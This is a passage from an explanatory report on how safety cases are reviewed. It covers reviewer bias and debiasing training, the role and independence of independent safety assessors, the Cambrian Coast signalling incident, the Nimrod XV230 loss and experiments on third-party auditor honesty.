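Some of that gap may come from what reviewers chose to write down, as Greenhalgh suspected in the *BMJ* experiment. Someone who likes a paper may feel less need to mention small flaws. Emerson and colleagues also tested whether reviewers preferred positive findings, which is different from already believing in the treatment. A later experiment on reviewers for a psychology conference, described by the science blogger Neuroskeptic, also suggests such a preference. It could still matter for safety cases, because their top-level claim is always a positive finding.

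A much larger online experiment, with 1,325 Finns, was similar to Tarnoff's test but had a very different result. Participants rated 50 fallacious arguments about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power on a scale from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified). The researchers asked them to be objective and consider only the quality of the justification. On average, participants gave 2.63 to fallacies that supported their own views and 1.98 to fallacies that opposed them. The gap is well over one standard deviation, a large effect by the standards of psychology.

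Participants' attitudes explained about 21% of the variation in these ratings on average, and their thinking styles and scientific literacy explained about 7%. People with better scientific reasoning were less biased, mainly because they were better at rejecting bad arguments for their own side. But participants who said they knew a lot about argumentation did little better than others once the researchers had accounted for attitudes and reasoning skills. Self-reported knowledge is a crude measure of argument expertise, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a course in logic would make a reviewer impartial.

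Few people feel as strongly about an infusion pump as they do about political topics such as euthanasia. Prior beliefs may therefore bias an assessor less if the assessor has never heard of the product. The bias may be as strong as it is on political topics in an official who has publicly supported a new reactor, or a campaigner who has spent years opposing it. The campaigner's bias would work in the opposite direction, making sound arguments look weak.

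Prior beliefs aren't always a source of error. Koehler noted that it can be reasonable to be more suspicious of a study that contradicts something well established, because the study is more likely to be wrong. The usual rule for updating a belief is

odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the system is safe, divided by the probability of seeing it if the system is unsafe. Suppose a reviewer has good reasons to think a pump is 90% likely to be safe, which is odds of 9 to 1. She then reads a safety case whose evidence would be just as likely if the pump were unsafe. The likelihood ratio is 1, so her odds should stay at 9 to 1.

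A reviewer may reasonably trust a pump for reasons that have nothing to do with its safety case. But if she tells the regulator that she is 90% confident in the pump, the regulator may think that the safety case persuaded her, when it contributed nothing. The regulator may also share her reasons for trusting the pump, and would then be counting them twice. Ladkin made the related point that a system may be safe even if the argument for its safety has many gaps. A reviewer can avoid the confusion by reporting separately how likely she thinks the system is to be safe and how well the document shows it.

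### Following the author's framing

A reviewer can make the same kind of mistake without any prior beliefs about the system. Nickerson describes an experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them. They could propose other sets of three, and Wason told them whether each set fitted the rule. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and tested only sets that fitted that guess, such as 8-10-12. If the real rule is "any numbers in increasing order", every such set gets a "yes", so these tests can't show that the guess is wrong. Proposing 3-5-7 would show it, because that set also gets a "yes" but doesn't fit the guess.

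The participants had nothing to gain from being right about even numbers, but they had one hypothesis in mind and looked only for cases that fitted it. A safety case also gives its reader a hypothesis, along with a list of tests that support it.

Nickerson also reports that people often consider only how well evidence fits a hypothesis, and forget to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. For example, the pump's free-flow alarm would have sounded just as often in its 500 tests if every nurse on the ward ignored it. The tests therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 for whether nurses respond, which means they provide no evidence either way.

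The author's framing can also hide what is missing. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. Some saw a version with whole branches removed, and they raised their estimates of the share of failures due to "all other problems" by far less than the missing branches warranted. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Although no participant was reviewing a safety case, a list of hazards with one missing is very similar to a diagram with a missing branch, and the experiment is some of the best evidence that domain expertise doesn't fully protect a reader from the author's framing. Readers do sometimes notice what is missing, as Greenwell's two reviewers both did when the airspace case left out handovers between regions.

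One-sidedness may even make a safety case more convincing. Nickerson cites Jonathan Baron's finding that many people rate one-sided arguments more highly than arguments that consider both sides. An author who discusses the pump's weaknesses might therefore get a worse reception than one who leaves them out. Robin Bloomfield, a safety-case specialist with decades of experience, seems to have noticed something similar in himself. In a 2025 conference talk, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, he asked why he had preferred the "worse" of two safety reports.

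Civil aviation in the United States partly guards against reviewers all framing a problem the same way, according to Ferrell (2014) in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, another post to the mailing list. Several specialists look at most of the evidence for an aircraft's compliance and in effect check one another, and at least one of them is supposed to be free from the project's cost and schedule pressures. Ferrell believed that this kept confirmation bias relatively low, but gave no figures. He said the arrangement fails when political pressure intrudes or when reviewers check the format of the data more than its technical content. Extra reviewers would help less if they all started from the manufacturer's list of hazards.

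Leveson's proposal to argue that the system is unsafe is probably most useful against this problem. Nickerson describes an experiment in which people rarely volunteered reasons against their own view but could produce them when explicitly asked. This suggests that some reviewers who miss a hazard could have thought of it if someone had told them to look for ways the pump might kill a patient. The instruction creates its own bias, since people who set out to prove danger will tend to find it, so somebody still has to judge whether the hazards they report are real. But a missed hazard may kill someone, which is worse than the extra analysis a false alarm usually requires of the developer.

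### Deferring to the author's standing

Ladkin objected to the term "confirmation bias" but accepted that readers might approve a safety case for bad reasons. A reader may not understand half of a long document because its writers know more mathematics, but can see that dedicated and honest people have put a great deal of work into it. Accepting the conclusion is then close to an act of faith. Such a reader may have had no opinion about the system before opening the document, so removing prior beliefs would not help.

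The closest experimental evidence again comes from medical journals. Kanu Okike and colleagues sent a made-up manuscript to reviewers for an orthopaedic journal, showing some of them the names of distinguished authors and others no names. Henry's *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige* reports that 87% of the reviewers who saw the names recommended publication, compared with 68% of those who didn't. This gap is slightly larger than the one in Emerson's trial.

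In Godlee's experiment at the *BMJ*, by contrast, hiding the authors' names did not change how many planted errors reviewers reported. The two results are compatible. Godlee's reviewers had no reason to think the test paper was by anyone famous, and reviewers may also find the same flaws in an admired author's work but forgive them more readily. If that happens with safety cases, a regulator would learn more from the reviewer's list of defects than from the final recommendation.

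An assessor of a safety case nearly always knows whose product it is, whereas a journal can hide the authors' names from reviewers. The developer's record may be relevant evidence, since a company with a history of careful testing is more likely to have tested carefully this time. But the record is little help in judging whether a particular step in the argument follows.

### Can training make reviewers less biased?

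The most relevant test of training involved people who assess risks to a whole country. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) recruited 71 analysts at a conference that concluded an unnamed European country's national risk assessment, and compared them with 118 master's students in risk-related programmes. After exclusions, they had complete results for 56 analysts and 116 students. The analysts made up more than half of the country's national risk analysts.

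Everyone completed a questionnaire, listened to a 15-minute lecture on biases, and worked through a group exercise modelled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in flight in 1986. They then answered a second questionnaire. The questions measured whether people chose evidence that could only confirm a hypothesis or evidence that could show it to be false. Some were about national risks (floods, nuclear safety and terrorism), and others were about unrelated topics.

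Before the training, the analysts were less biased than the students on both kinds of question, although the researchers had expected this only for questions about risk. The training reduced bias by a similar amount in both groups, but substantial bias remained. On a scale from 0 (no biased answers) to 1 (all answers biased), none of the analysts' averages fell below 0.35, before or after training, and none of the students' fell below 0.45.

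The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may be due to practice with the first questionnaire. The researchers swapped the two sets of questions for half of the participants, which controls for one set being easier but not for practice. They also retested everyone on the same day, so they could not have detected the kind of fading that followed Schroter's workshops. Heerma van Voss and colleagues cite earlier research in which the benefits of debiasing training carried over to decisions outside the classroom.

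The training might help someone reading a safety case decide what further evidence to demand from a manufacturer, because that is quite similar to choosing a test that could prove a hypothesis wrong. Noticing that an alarm doesn't stop the flow of a drug is less similar, and the training gives no practice in resisting a famous company's reputation. It takes only about 40 minutes per person, so it could be worthwhile even if the benefit is modest.

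The researchers also asked participants how biased they were compared with the average person. Both groups considered themselves less biased than average, before and after the training, and their ratings were essentially uncorrelated with how biased their answers were. A regulator can therefore learn very little from an assessor's sincere assurance that they read a safety case with an open mind.

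## What does an independent safety assessor do, and what must one know?

Assessors are poor judges of their own bias, so organisations that hire an independent safety assessor (ISA) keep the assessor separate from the project, write down what the job includes, and ask for evidence of competence.

The role entered British defence in 1991, when the Ministry of Defence had no outside safety regulator. In *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments*, Froome (2005) describes how he and Robin Bloomfield wrote it into the ministry's safety standard. They modelled it on a nuclear operator's safety department, which was independent of the people running the plants all the way up to the board. They called the role "assessor", but a steering committee changed the word to "auditor" late in the drafting, which Froome says has caused confusion ever since. Defence projects kept using "auditor", while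 railways preferred "assessor" for essentially the same job.

### From appointment to opinion

Most of what follows comes from model contract terms that DE&S (2011), the ministry's equipment-buying organisation, wrote after the loss of the Nimrod. The ministry has since revised the standard they are based on, so some details may have changed.

The project team that is buying the equipment usually appoints the ISA, though it may tell the contractor to do so. The team should first write terms of reference, a lesson DE&S took from the Nimrod inquiry, which had criticised QinetiQ's work as independent adviser. The contract also has to give the ISA access to subcontractors and suppliers, who could otherwise refuse it. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Assessors* (2015) rules out making an ISA's payment depend on the client accepting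 the conclusions. Four British professional bodies support the group, and one of them, the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), publishes its guidance.

Next, the assessor writes a plan that sets how much of the safety case to examine. The group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) distinguishes coverage (how many strands of the argument the assessor follows) from depth (how far down each strand). Both should increase with the worst harm the system could do and with the likelihood that the safety case contains serious errors. A developer's experience can raise or lower that likelihood, because it reduces mistakes from unfamiliarity but can lead to complacency.

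The assessor must not use the risk estimate in a safety case to decide how closely to review the case. Otherwise, a case whose estimate is wrongly close to zero would get only a light review, which would probably miss the error.

A light assessment of the infusion pump might check that two or three hazards each have a plausible control. A rigorous one would examine the controls for every hazard, repeat the keying-error calculation by a different method, and search systematically for hazards the manufacturer left out. The working group recommends full coverage for complex, novel or high-risk systems, and thinks sampling is usually enough for low-risk systems or modest variants of established ones.

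The work itself has three main parts:

- **Document review.** The assessor reads the safety requirements, hazard log, test reports and safety case, looking for errors, gaps and contradictions.
- **Process audit.** The assessor checks whether engineers did what their plans promised. This can include sitting in on hazard meetings, but only as an observer who takes no part in the decisions.
- **Independent analysis.** The assessor does some of the technical work again or in a different way, for example by building a separate model of how often the software will fail.

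The last part gives the assessor some protection against the author's framing. *Independent Safety Assessment in the Railway Industry*, an undated set of slides by Spalding, a rail assessor, advises assessors to identify the safety risks independently, perhaps in a structured brainstorm, and to "look for what is missing".

The ISA records each problem in an issues log and tracks it until it is resolved. DE&S wants the ISA to send reports to the contractor and the project manager at the same time, and to separate fact and evidence from opinion. The client may comment on a draft but may not veto it or insist on changes.

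In the final report, the independent safety assessor (ISA) assesses the safety argument, lists the documents examined, and gives conclusions and recommendations. The report is only an opinion, and the project team may overrule its recommendations as long as the team records a solid justification. Unlike a regulator, the ISA cannot stop a project, but has a duty to take serious unresolved concerns to the safety authorities, even if those concerns fall outside the terms of reference.

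### Audit, assessment and advice

Suppose an ISA is looking at the pump's free-flow alarm. In an audit, the ISA checks whether the manufacturer ran the tests in its plan, and finds that it ran all 500. In an assessment, the ISA judges whether those tests show that free flow won't kill a patient, and finds that they don't, because an alarm does not stop the drug. Telling the manufacturer to fit a second valve that closes automatically would be advice.

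Froome argues that an independent safety assessor has to assess as well as audit, because safety is a property of the equipment, not of the process that produced it. A company can follow an excellent procedure and still build a dangerous pump. He adds that a contractor may not withhold failure data on the grounds that analysing it isn't an auditor's job.

Advice is more of a problem, because if the manufacturer fits the valve that the ISA suggested, the ISA then has to judge its own idea and has an interest in its success. Froome describes a "classic problem" in which a contractor asks the ISA to rewrite the parts of the safety documents that the ISA found unsatisfactory. An ISA who does so has written part of the argument, and the project no longer has an independent opinion on that part.

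But an ISA who rejects something without saying why is not much use either. The usual compromise is to allow only general advice that the ISA would give to any similar project. The working group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) allows an assessor to explain how to interpret a standard or what tends to follow from choosing a certain technology, but not to recommend a technology, a design option or a specific way to control a hazard. Spalding tells assessors not to suggest solutions when they report concerns.

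General advice is hard to keep separate from recommendations in conversation. An ISA who says that automatic valves have worked well in other pumps is giving general advice, but the manufacturer will probably hear a recommendation. DE&S suggests hiring separate consultants when a project needs detailed help. This preserves the ISA's independence, but the project pays a second group of experts to understand a flaw that the ISA already understands.

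### What an assessor has to know

The working group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) divides competence into three kinds. Technical competence covers safety analysis, risk management principles, and auditing and assessment skills. Knowledge covers the kind of system and its technology, the relevant laws and standards, and other engineering disciplines such as software and human factors. Behavioural competence covers conduct and character, including interviewing, communicating, making a judgement, and "not being inappropriately influenced".

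An ISA can support a claim of competence with past projects on a CV, training records, qualifications, peer-reviewed papers, or work on standards and safety committees. Training alone is not sufficient. The buyer may check the records and interview the candidate. The framework describes three levels of competence: a supervised practitioner, a practitioner who can work alone, and an expert who can handle novel situations and knows how systems have failed.

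Applied to the pump, the framework might look like this. The examples of evidence are illustrative.

| Flaw or difficulty | Competence needed | Evidence a buyer might accept |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm does not stop the drug | Technical: assessing safety arguments | Safety cases the person has assessed before |
| 300 trial programmings are far too few | Technical: safety analysis, with some human factors | A relevant degree, or a published reliability analysis |
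| A nurse hangs a bag ten times too strong | Knowledge of hospital drugs and pumps | Years of work in a hospital pharmacy |
| The bolus tests used old software | Technical: auditing | An examined audit course, and past audits of software changes |
| The manufacturer presses the ISA to drop a finding | Behavioural | An interview, since a CV shows little |

The old software is also a matter of access, which the buyer has to secure in the contract.

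Two of these competences get less attention than they deserve. The framework names many specialised techniques, but it covers the skill of judging whether a premise supports a conclusion only indirectly, under headings such as assessing safety cases. Greenwell's comparison of two reviewers suggested, on very thin evidence, that this skill makes a difference. According to the framework, buyers also do not usually specify behavioural competences when they hire an ISA. These competences matter because an assessor who finds the flaw with the alarm but gives way under pressure protects the patient no better than one who missed it.

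The framework also asks ISAs to know their own limitations, although the national risk analysts were poor judges of theirs where bias was concerned.

### Matching the assessor to the risk

Few projects could afford a large outside team for every minor change, so rail engineers match the assessor's independence to how much depends on the system. They use safety integrity levels (SILs), which run from 1 to 4 and express how dependably a safety function must work. Spalding lists the following recommendations from the Yellow Book, an older British rail guide that took them from an international standard.

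| Who assesses | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Independent department | – | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Not recommended |
| Independent organisation | – | – | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

A colleague who didn't work on the project can do the assessment at SIL 1, but SIL 4 requires an outside organisation. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, used a similar scale with three levels of assessment. As complexity and potential risk increased, the assessment went deeper and the assessor had to be more independent. Only ISA companies that Network Rail had accredited could carry out the highest level.

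European Union law uses a threshold instead of a scale. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), whoever proposes a change to the railway decides whether it is significant for safety. The proposer considers the worst credible failure, how novel and complex the change is, whether anyone can monitor and reverse it, and the combined effect of earlier small changes. A significant change needs an independent assessment; otherwise, the proposer only has to document the decision. This saves a great deal of work on trivial changes, but unless national rules define significance, the organisation that would be assessed makes the first judgement about whether an assessment is needed.

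The assessor, which the regulation calls an assessment body, can be an individual or an organisation. It can belong to the proposer's own company if it is independent and competent. It must understand the change thoroughly, assess the processes for managing safety and quality, and check how the proposer applied them. Its report does not bind the proposer, who must justify any disagreement in writing.

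An assessment body also needs official approval. A national accreditation body can accredit it, or another national body can "recognise" it against the same criteria. The national safety authority can also act as an assessment body. Recognition generally lasts at most five years, with periodic checks. If other countries won't need to accept the assessment, the safety authority may agree to relax some criteria, but not those for competence, independence and impartiality. ERA's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment*, a page from the EU's railway agency, still presents the regulation as the governing rule in 2026, and ERA's *Recognition* lists a 2015 amendment as the latest.

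Once a proposer has accepted a system through this process, later assessment bodies may not question the earlier report, as long as the conditions of use are the same and the standard of acceptable risk is equivalent. The rule saves manufacturers from having to pay for the same assessment in every country, but it also gives later assessors less opportunity to find a flaw the first one missed.

### A serious finding that the assessor closed

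An incident in Wales shows how relying on someone else's review can go wrong. On 20 October 2017, a passenger train on the Cambrian Coast line went through a 30 km/h speed restriction at about 80 km/h. The restriction was meant to give people at a level crossing enough time to see a train coming. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reported in *Cambrian Coast line* (2019) that a signalling computer had restarted the night before and lost all of the line's temporary speed restrictions, while the signallers' screen continued to show them in place. The same software was responsible for reloading the restrictions and updating the screen, so a single failure removed the restrictions and kept the signallers from seeing that they were gone.

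The ISA, Lloyd's Register Rail, had raised a closely related concern years earlier. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had adapted the software from a version for a French high-speed line, and its safety report covered mainly the differences between the two. Lloyd's Register Rail asked for proof that somebody had independently assessed the French version in full, and put this finding in its most serious category.

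Ansaldo STS replied that no separate safety case for the product existed, because the French railway company SNCF had not required one. Instead, it sent SNCF's review of a document about the entire French signalling system. The review raised five issues relevant to the software, all of which the French project had closed. Lloyd's Register Rail judged this sufficient and closed its finding. But the French system was not yet in service. Its engineers later changed it to store speed restrictions in memory that survives a restart, and the Welsh system never got that change.

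RAIB thinks Network Rail's review panel might have demanded more assurance about the design if Lloyd's Register Rail had asked for more evidence or left the finding open, though the investigators had the advantage of knowing where the fault was. The assessor was competent enough to ask the right question, but it failed by accepting an answer to a different one, because SNCF had reviewed an earlier stage of a broader system.

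RAIB reminded assessors to understand the scope and thoroughness of another body's review before they accept its conclusions. This is in slight tension with the EU rule against questioning earlier reports. An assessor can follow both by checking closely whether the old and new uses match. In the Cambrian case, that would probably have meant asking what had changed in France.

### Who judges whether the team is complete?

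Hardly anyone has expertise in statistics, software auditing and pharmacy and can also negotiate tactfully but stubbornly. Froome and DE&S therefore prefer teams for most projects, and according to the working group's code, one person is unlikely to be enough for a complex system. The team has to be competent as a whole, and its members can check one another's work.

The lead assessor is the first person responsible for noticing if the team lacks an important skill, and usually writes the plan, which has to explain how the team will fill any gaps. But a lead assessor who has never thought about drug concentrations may not realise that the team needs a pharmacist. The client is the next person who should notice. In its procurement guidance, the Independent Safety Assurance Working Group says that people who judge an ISA's competence should be competent to do so. A client who isn't can hire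 a safety adviser to help, but then has to choose a competent one.

Froome suggests a more practical method, though he intends it for monitoring an ISA's performance. The client can go through the safety argument and check that the ISA has covered each part. A client could also use this method before the work starts, by asking who on the team will examine each claim and what qualifies them to do so. This would show that nobody on the pump's team understands statistics, but not that the team lacks a pharmacist, because the manufacturer made no claim about drug concentration for a pharmacist to examine.

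A team with the right expertise can also leave important work unassessed if nobody is assigned to assess it. For the Cambrian project, Network Rail knew it had little experience of the new signalling technology, so it took on contract staff who had worked on similar projects, set up review groups with outside experts, and appointed an ISA. According to *Cambrian Coast line*, neither the review groups' remits nor the ISA's included critically assessing the specifications for the software that later failed. RAIB recommended that Network Rail define the role of independent assessors, among other things, in a mandatory procedure. According to the *Recommendation Status Report* (2023), Network Rail has since reported that its response is complete.

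Accreditation is supposed to take some of this burden off the client. In 2005, the only British scheme in which an independent third party assessed ISAs had very few registrants, according to Froome. Cheeseman (2017), in *international Engineering Safety Management Independent Assessment Accreditation*, found mandatory schemes for the bodies that European rail law requires, but as far as he could tell, no one assessed independent assessors in general. His company was launching a voluntary, "light-touch" scheme based on training, experience and demonstrable competence. The company also sold the training, and he offered no evidence that accredited assessors did better work.

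No one else appears to have such evidence either. ERA says the purpose of accreditation is "a similar quality of independent assessment", but that quality could be similar and still mediocre. The European Commission required the agency to report by May 2018 on experience with accreditation and on the regulation's overall effectiveness, but did not ask for any measure of what assessors miss.

The Cambrian case is weak evidence that accreditation changes how assessors work. Ricardo Rail, which had taken over Lloyd's Register Rail, told RAIB that it had revised its processes as part of gaining accreditation. It said it now checked more systematically that developers had identified all reasonably foreseeable hazards, written down their assumptions, and carried out every safety requirement. These changes are sensible, and checking that assumptions were written down might have exposed the reliance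 on an unfinished French design. But this is Ricardo Rail's own account, and nobody has measured whether the company finds more flaws as a result.

The value of an accreditation probably depends on the type of evidence behind it. Editors' ratings were a better guide to which journal reviewers would catch errors than whether the reviewers had taken a short course. If safety assessors are similar, accreditation bodies would learn more from reading an applicant's past assessments than from a list of courses the applicant has taken. They could also give each applicant a safety case with known flaws and count how many the applicant finds.

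## Does independence make a reviewer more reliable?

Even a very competent assessor is no use if they don't read the safety case. QinetiQ, a defence technology company formerly part of the Ministry of Defence, had the standing and expertise to review the safety case for the Nimrod, the aircraft Leveson mentions in her criticism of safety cases. It signed off the work without reading any of the manufacturer's reports.

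The usual argument for independence is that a reviewer who gains nothing from a favourable verdict will look harder and speak more freely. But a reviewer can be independent of one party and not another. QinetiQ, for example, was separate from the Nimrod's manufacturer but wanted to keep its customer happy.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air and flew on towards its surveillance area in Afghanistan. Eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew had warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Within a minute the fire had broken through the pressure hull. The crew turned for Kandahar and declared an emergency, but their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning. A Harrier pilot overhead then reported that the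 Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died.

The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to examine how the ministry had managed the aircraft's safety. The government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces its executive summary. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct in a compartment next to a fuel tank. Engineers had created the danger in three stages, fitting the original duct in about 1969, adding a cooling system with more hot ducting in about 1979, and installing permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989.

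Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it, so investigators can only say where the fuel probably came from. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, said nobody would ever conclusively determine the cause, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt about the duct, and a British and an American accident investigation agency had confirmed the main conclusions of an earlier military inquiry.

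The Nimrod's safety case should have dealt with this danger. BAE Systems wrote the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, and the ministry's Nimrod project team completed the third in 2005. The safety case listed the fatal danger as hazard H73, although Haddon-Cave says it missed the key dangers. Nobody had assessed H73 properly. Unlike with the infusion pump and its wrong drug bag, a reviewer did not have to think of a hazard that the author had left out.

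Haddon-Cave's Review criticises all three organisations:

- **BAE Systems** rushed the work. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that it had finished the job, and it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved.
- **The ministry's project team** put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and accepted them. When the team later dealt with the unresolved hazards itself, it classed H73 as "Tolerable".
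- **QinetiQ** sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and did not check BAE's work properly before signing it off. Haddon-Cave called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant".

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

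### Was QinetiQ independent?

Haddon-Cave found that the project team had failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case, and that QinetiQ had never clarified its own role. *Challenges for MoD ISAs* (David, 2012), a presentation by a safety consultant, describes QinetiQ as acting as the independent assessor without formally being the auditor, and as an adviser in practice. The case is therefore a poor test of what a properly appointed assessor would have done. It is better evidence that calling a company independent achieves little if nobody has agreed what it has to check.

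QinetiQ also had a commercial reason to be compliant. David cites passages in the Review that describe tension between QinetiQ and the project team, and QinetiQ's anxiety to stay on good terms with the team and not lose business. The team was QinetiQ's customer and was itself under pressure to deliver savings, and reopening the safety case would have made more work for it.

The company's ownership was changing at the same time. The National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007) records that the ministry sold 37.5% of the business in February 2003 and floated it on the stock market in February 2006. So at the 2004 handover, QinetiQ was advising a team from a ministry that still partly owned it, while preparing to operate as a commercial company. However, the audit office was examining whether taxpayers had got a good deal, and the overlap in dates doesn't show that privatisation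 affected the safety work.

Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the project team was the customer and it didn't read the reports carefully either. Haddon-Cave says the safety case became a paperwork exercise because of a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. A long record is some evidence of safety, but the Nimrod got its permanent refuelling equipment only about halfway through that period, and the RAF had been using the fleet more heavily since the late 1990s. A hot-air duct had also ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, before the safety case was complete. A company with no commercial ties to the ministry could easily have made the same assumption.

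*DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems for certification, is more pessimistic about what any reviewer could have done. Accidents like the Nimrod's have causes ranging from bad design to inadequate maintenance and poor regulation. The report argues that a safety case covering all of them in full would be too complex for any evaluator to find every flaw in it. It also argues that the Nimrod's safety case drew attention away from the simple requirement to keep fuel away from sources of ignition outside the engines' combustion chambers.

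This is a fair warning about long safety cases, but a reviewer of this one could probably have just asked which potentially catastrophic hazards were still open, without finding every flaw. We don't know whether a diligent reader would have got lost in the detail, because the people responsible for reading the reports carefully did not do so.

### An earlier warning, and a dispute about dates

In 1997 senior RAF officers had asked a different group of reviewers, the air force's own Inspectorate of Flight Safety, for a wide-ranging independent review of the Nimrod fleet. The team reported in July 1998 that the fleet had too few people, that experience was declining, and that shrinking resources conflicted with growing demands. According to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Nimrod Review, the report was dismissed in the notes of a meeting two months later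 as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus".

Haddon-Cave thought the inspectors' warnings proved very prescient. The inspectors were less independent of the Nimrod than QinetiQ was, because they belonged to the same air force as the people they were criticising, but they did a far better job. However, they had no power to make anyone act on their warnings.

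Haddon-Cave dates the decline in the ministry's management of airworthiness from a 1998 defence review, which led to years of cuts and reorganisation. The ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Critics say the decline began earlier. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an unsigned web page, traces the failures to a 1987 RAF supply policy that took effect in January 1988, and says that internal audits reported the damage throughout the 1990s. It accuses Haddon-Cave of disregarding this evidence without telling his readers that it existed.

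The page attaches only the 1998 inspection report, which can't establish what happened a decade earlier, although the inspectors described problems that had clearly built up before the defence review. If the critics are right, some of the blame moves to earlier officials, but that doesn't change what QinetiQ did in 2004. According to the page, the leader of the Nimrod project team should have inherited a continuously maintained safety case, and he did more than his predecessors by commissioning one.

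The dispute is also relevant to how people judge a reviewer's independence. In *Normalisation of Deviance*, Pennington notes that Haddon-Cave's team worked in Ministry of Defence premises with some staff on loan from the ministry, but says that the team's conclusions and its naming of individuals leave no doubt about its independence. Harsh conclusions are good evidence that a reviewer was willing to offend, but weaker evidence that the reviewer followed every line of inquiry, which is what the critics dispute.

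The ministry accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations and created an independent authority for military airworthiness (Haddon-Cave, *Nimrod Review*, statement of December 2009). QinetiQ commissioned its own inquiry into how to make its safety work independent and effective, and then created the post of group safety director (GovConWire, 2010).

### Changing who pays the auditor

One accident can't show whether a different arrangement would have produced a better review. The strongest evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired private auditors to report on their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues, describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for some plants and kept it for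 others.

The sample consisted of 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that promotes the evaluation of development programmes. The control group carried on as before. For the 233 plants in the treatment group, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no choice.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
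- They had independent agencies recheck a random selection of the auditors' reports.
- In the second year, they paid the auditors a bonus for accuracy.

Duflo and her colleagues found that the old system was "largely corrupted". Its auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. Suppose the limit is 100 units. Honest readings from hundreds of plants would be spread out, with some at 60, some at 110 and a few at 200. If most reported readings are between 90 and 99, either the plants are keeping their emissions just under the limit with unusual precision or the auditors are reporting the numbers their clients need.

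Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and were less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants also polluted less. Auditors do not directly control emissions, so managers presumably expected an honest report and cut pollution beforehand to avoid trouble. Developers of safety-critical systems might respond similarly if they expected a strict review, in which case some of the benefit would come before the review began.

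One main limitation of the experiment as evidence about safety cases is that the treatment plants all got random assignment, central payment and rechecking together, so their results can't show how much each change contributed. Comparing the two years might give some idea of what the bonus added, but other things could also have changed between them.

An emissions reading is also much easier to check than an opinion about an argument, because another team can measure the same chimney again. If an ISA says that an infusion pump's safety case is sound, no instrument can show otherwise, and a second assessor who disagrees may be the one who is wrong. Paying ISAs for accuracy would first require a way to measure it.

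Random assignment and central payment would be easier to copy. British guidance already says that an ISA's fee must not depend on the client accepting the conclusions, but the client still usually chooses the ISA. An assessor who hopes for more work may therefore soften a report, as QinetiQ may have done. Even if no assessor does this, clients can learn which assessors are lenient and hire those. If one assessor in ten is lenient, that one could end up with far more than a tenth of the work. Assigning assessors at random from a qualified list would prevent both problems, although the list would have to be long enough to include people who understand the system.

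A client's power over the assessor can also make reviews stricter. David says the ministry expects "hard questions" from its ISAs and has terminated contracts with some who did not seem challenging enough. The effect of payment depends on what the payer wants. The owner of a polluting plant wants the plant to pass. A defence ministry ought to want a safe aircraft, but a project team with a savings target may want a finished document.

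### Biases that auditors don't notice

An auditor who writes down 95 after measuring 140 knows that the report is false. Conflicts of interest can also distort an honest person's judgement, which is harder to detect or deter. After a series of American financial scandals, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposed moral seduction theory to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. One explanation is that self-interest works automatically, while considering duties to others takes deliberate effort.

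A researcher can test whether someone affiliated with one side of a dispute is lying or mistaken by asking for a public statement, and then for a private judgement with a cash reward for being right. If the person is knowingly slanting the public statement, the slant should disappear from the private judgement, where it would lose them money. If the slant remains, the person probably believes it.

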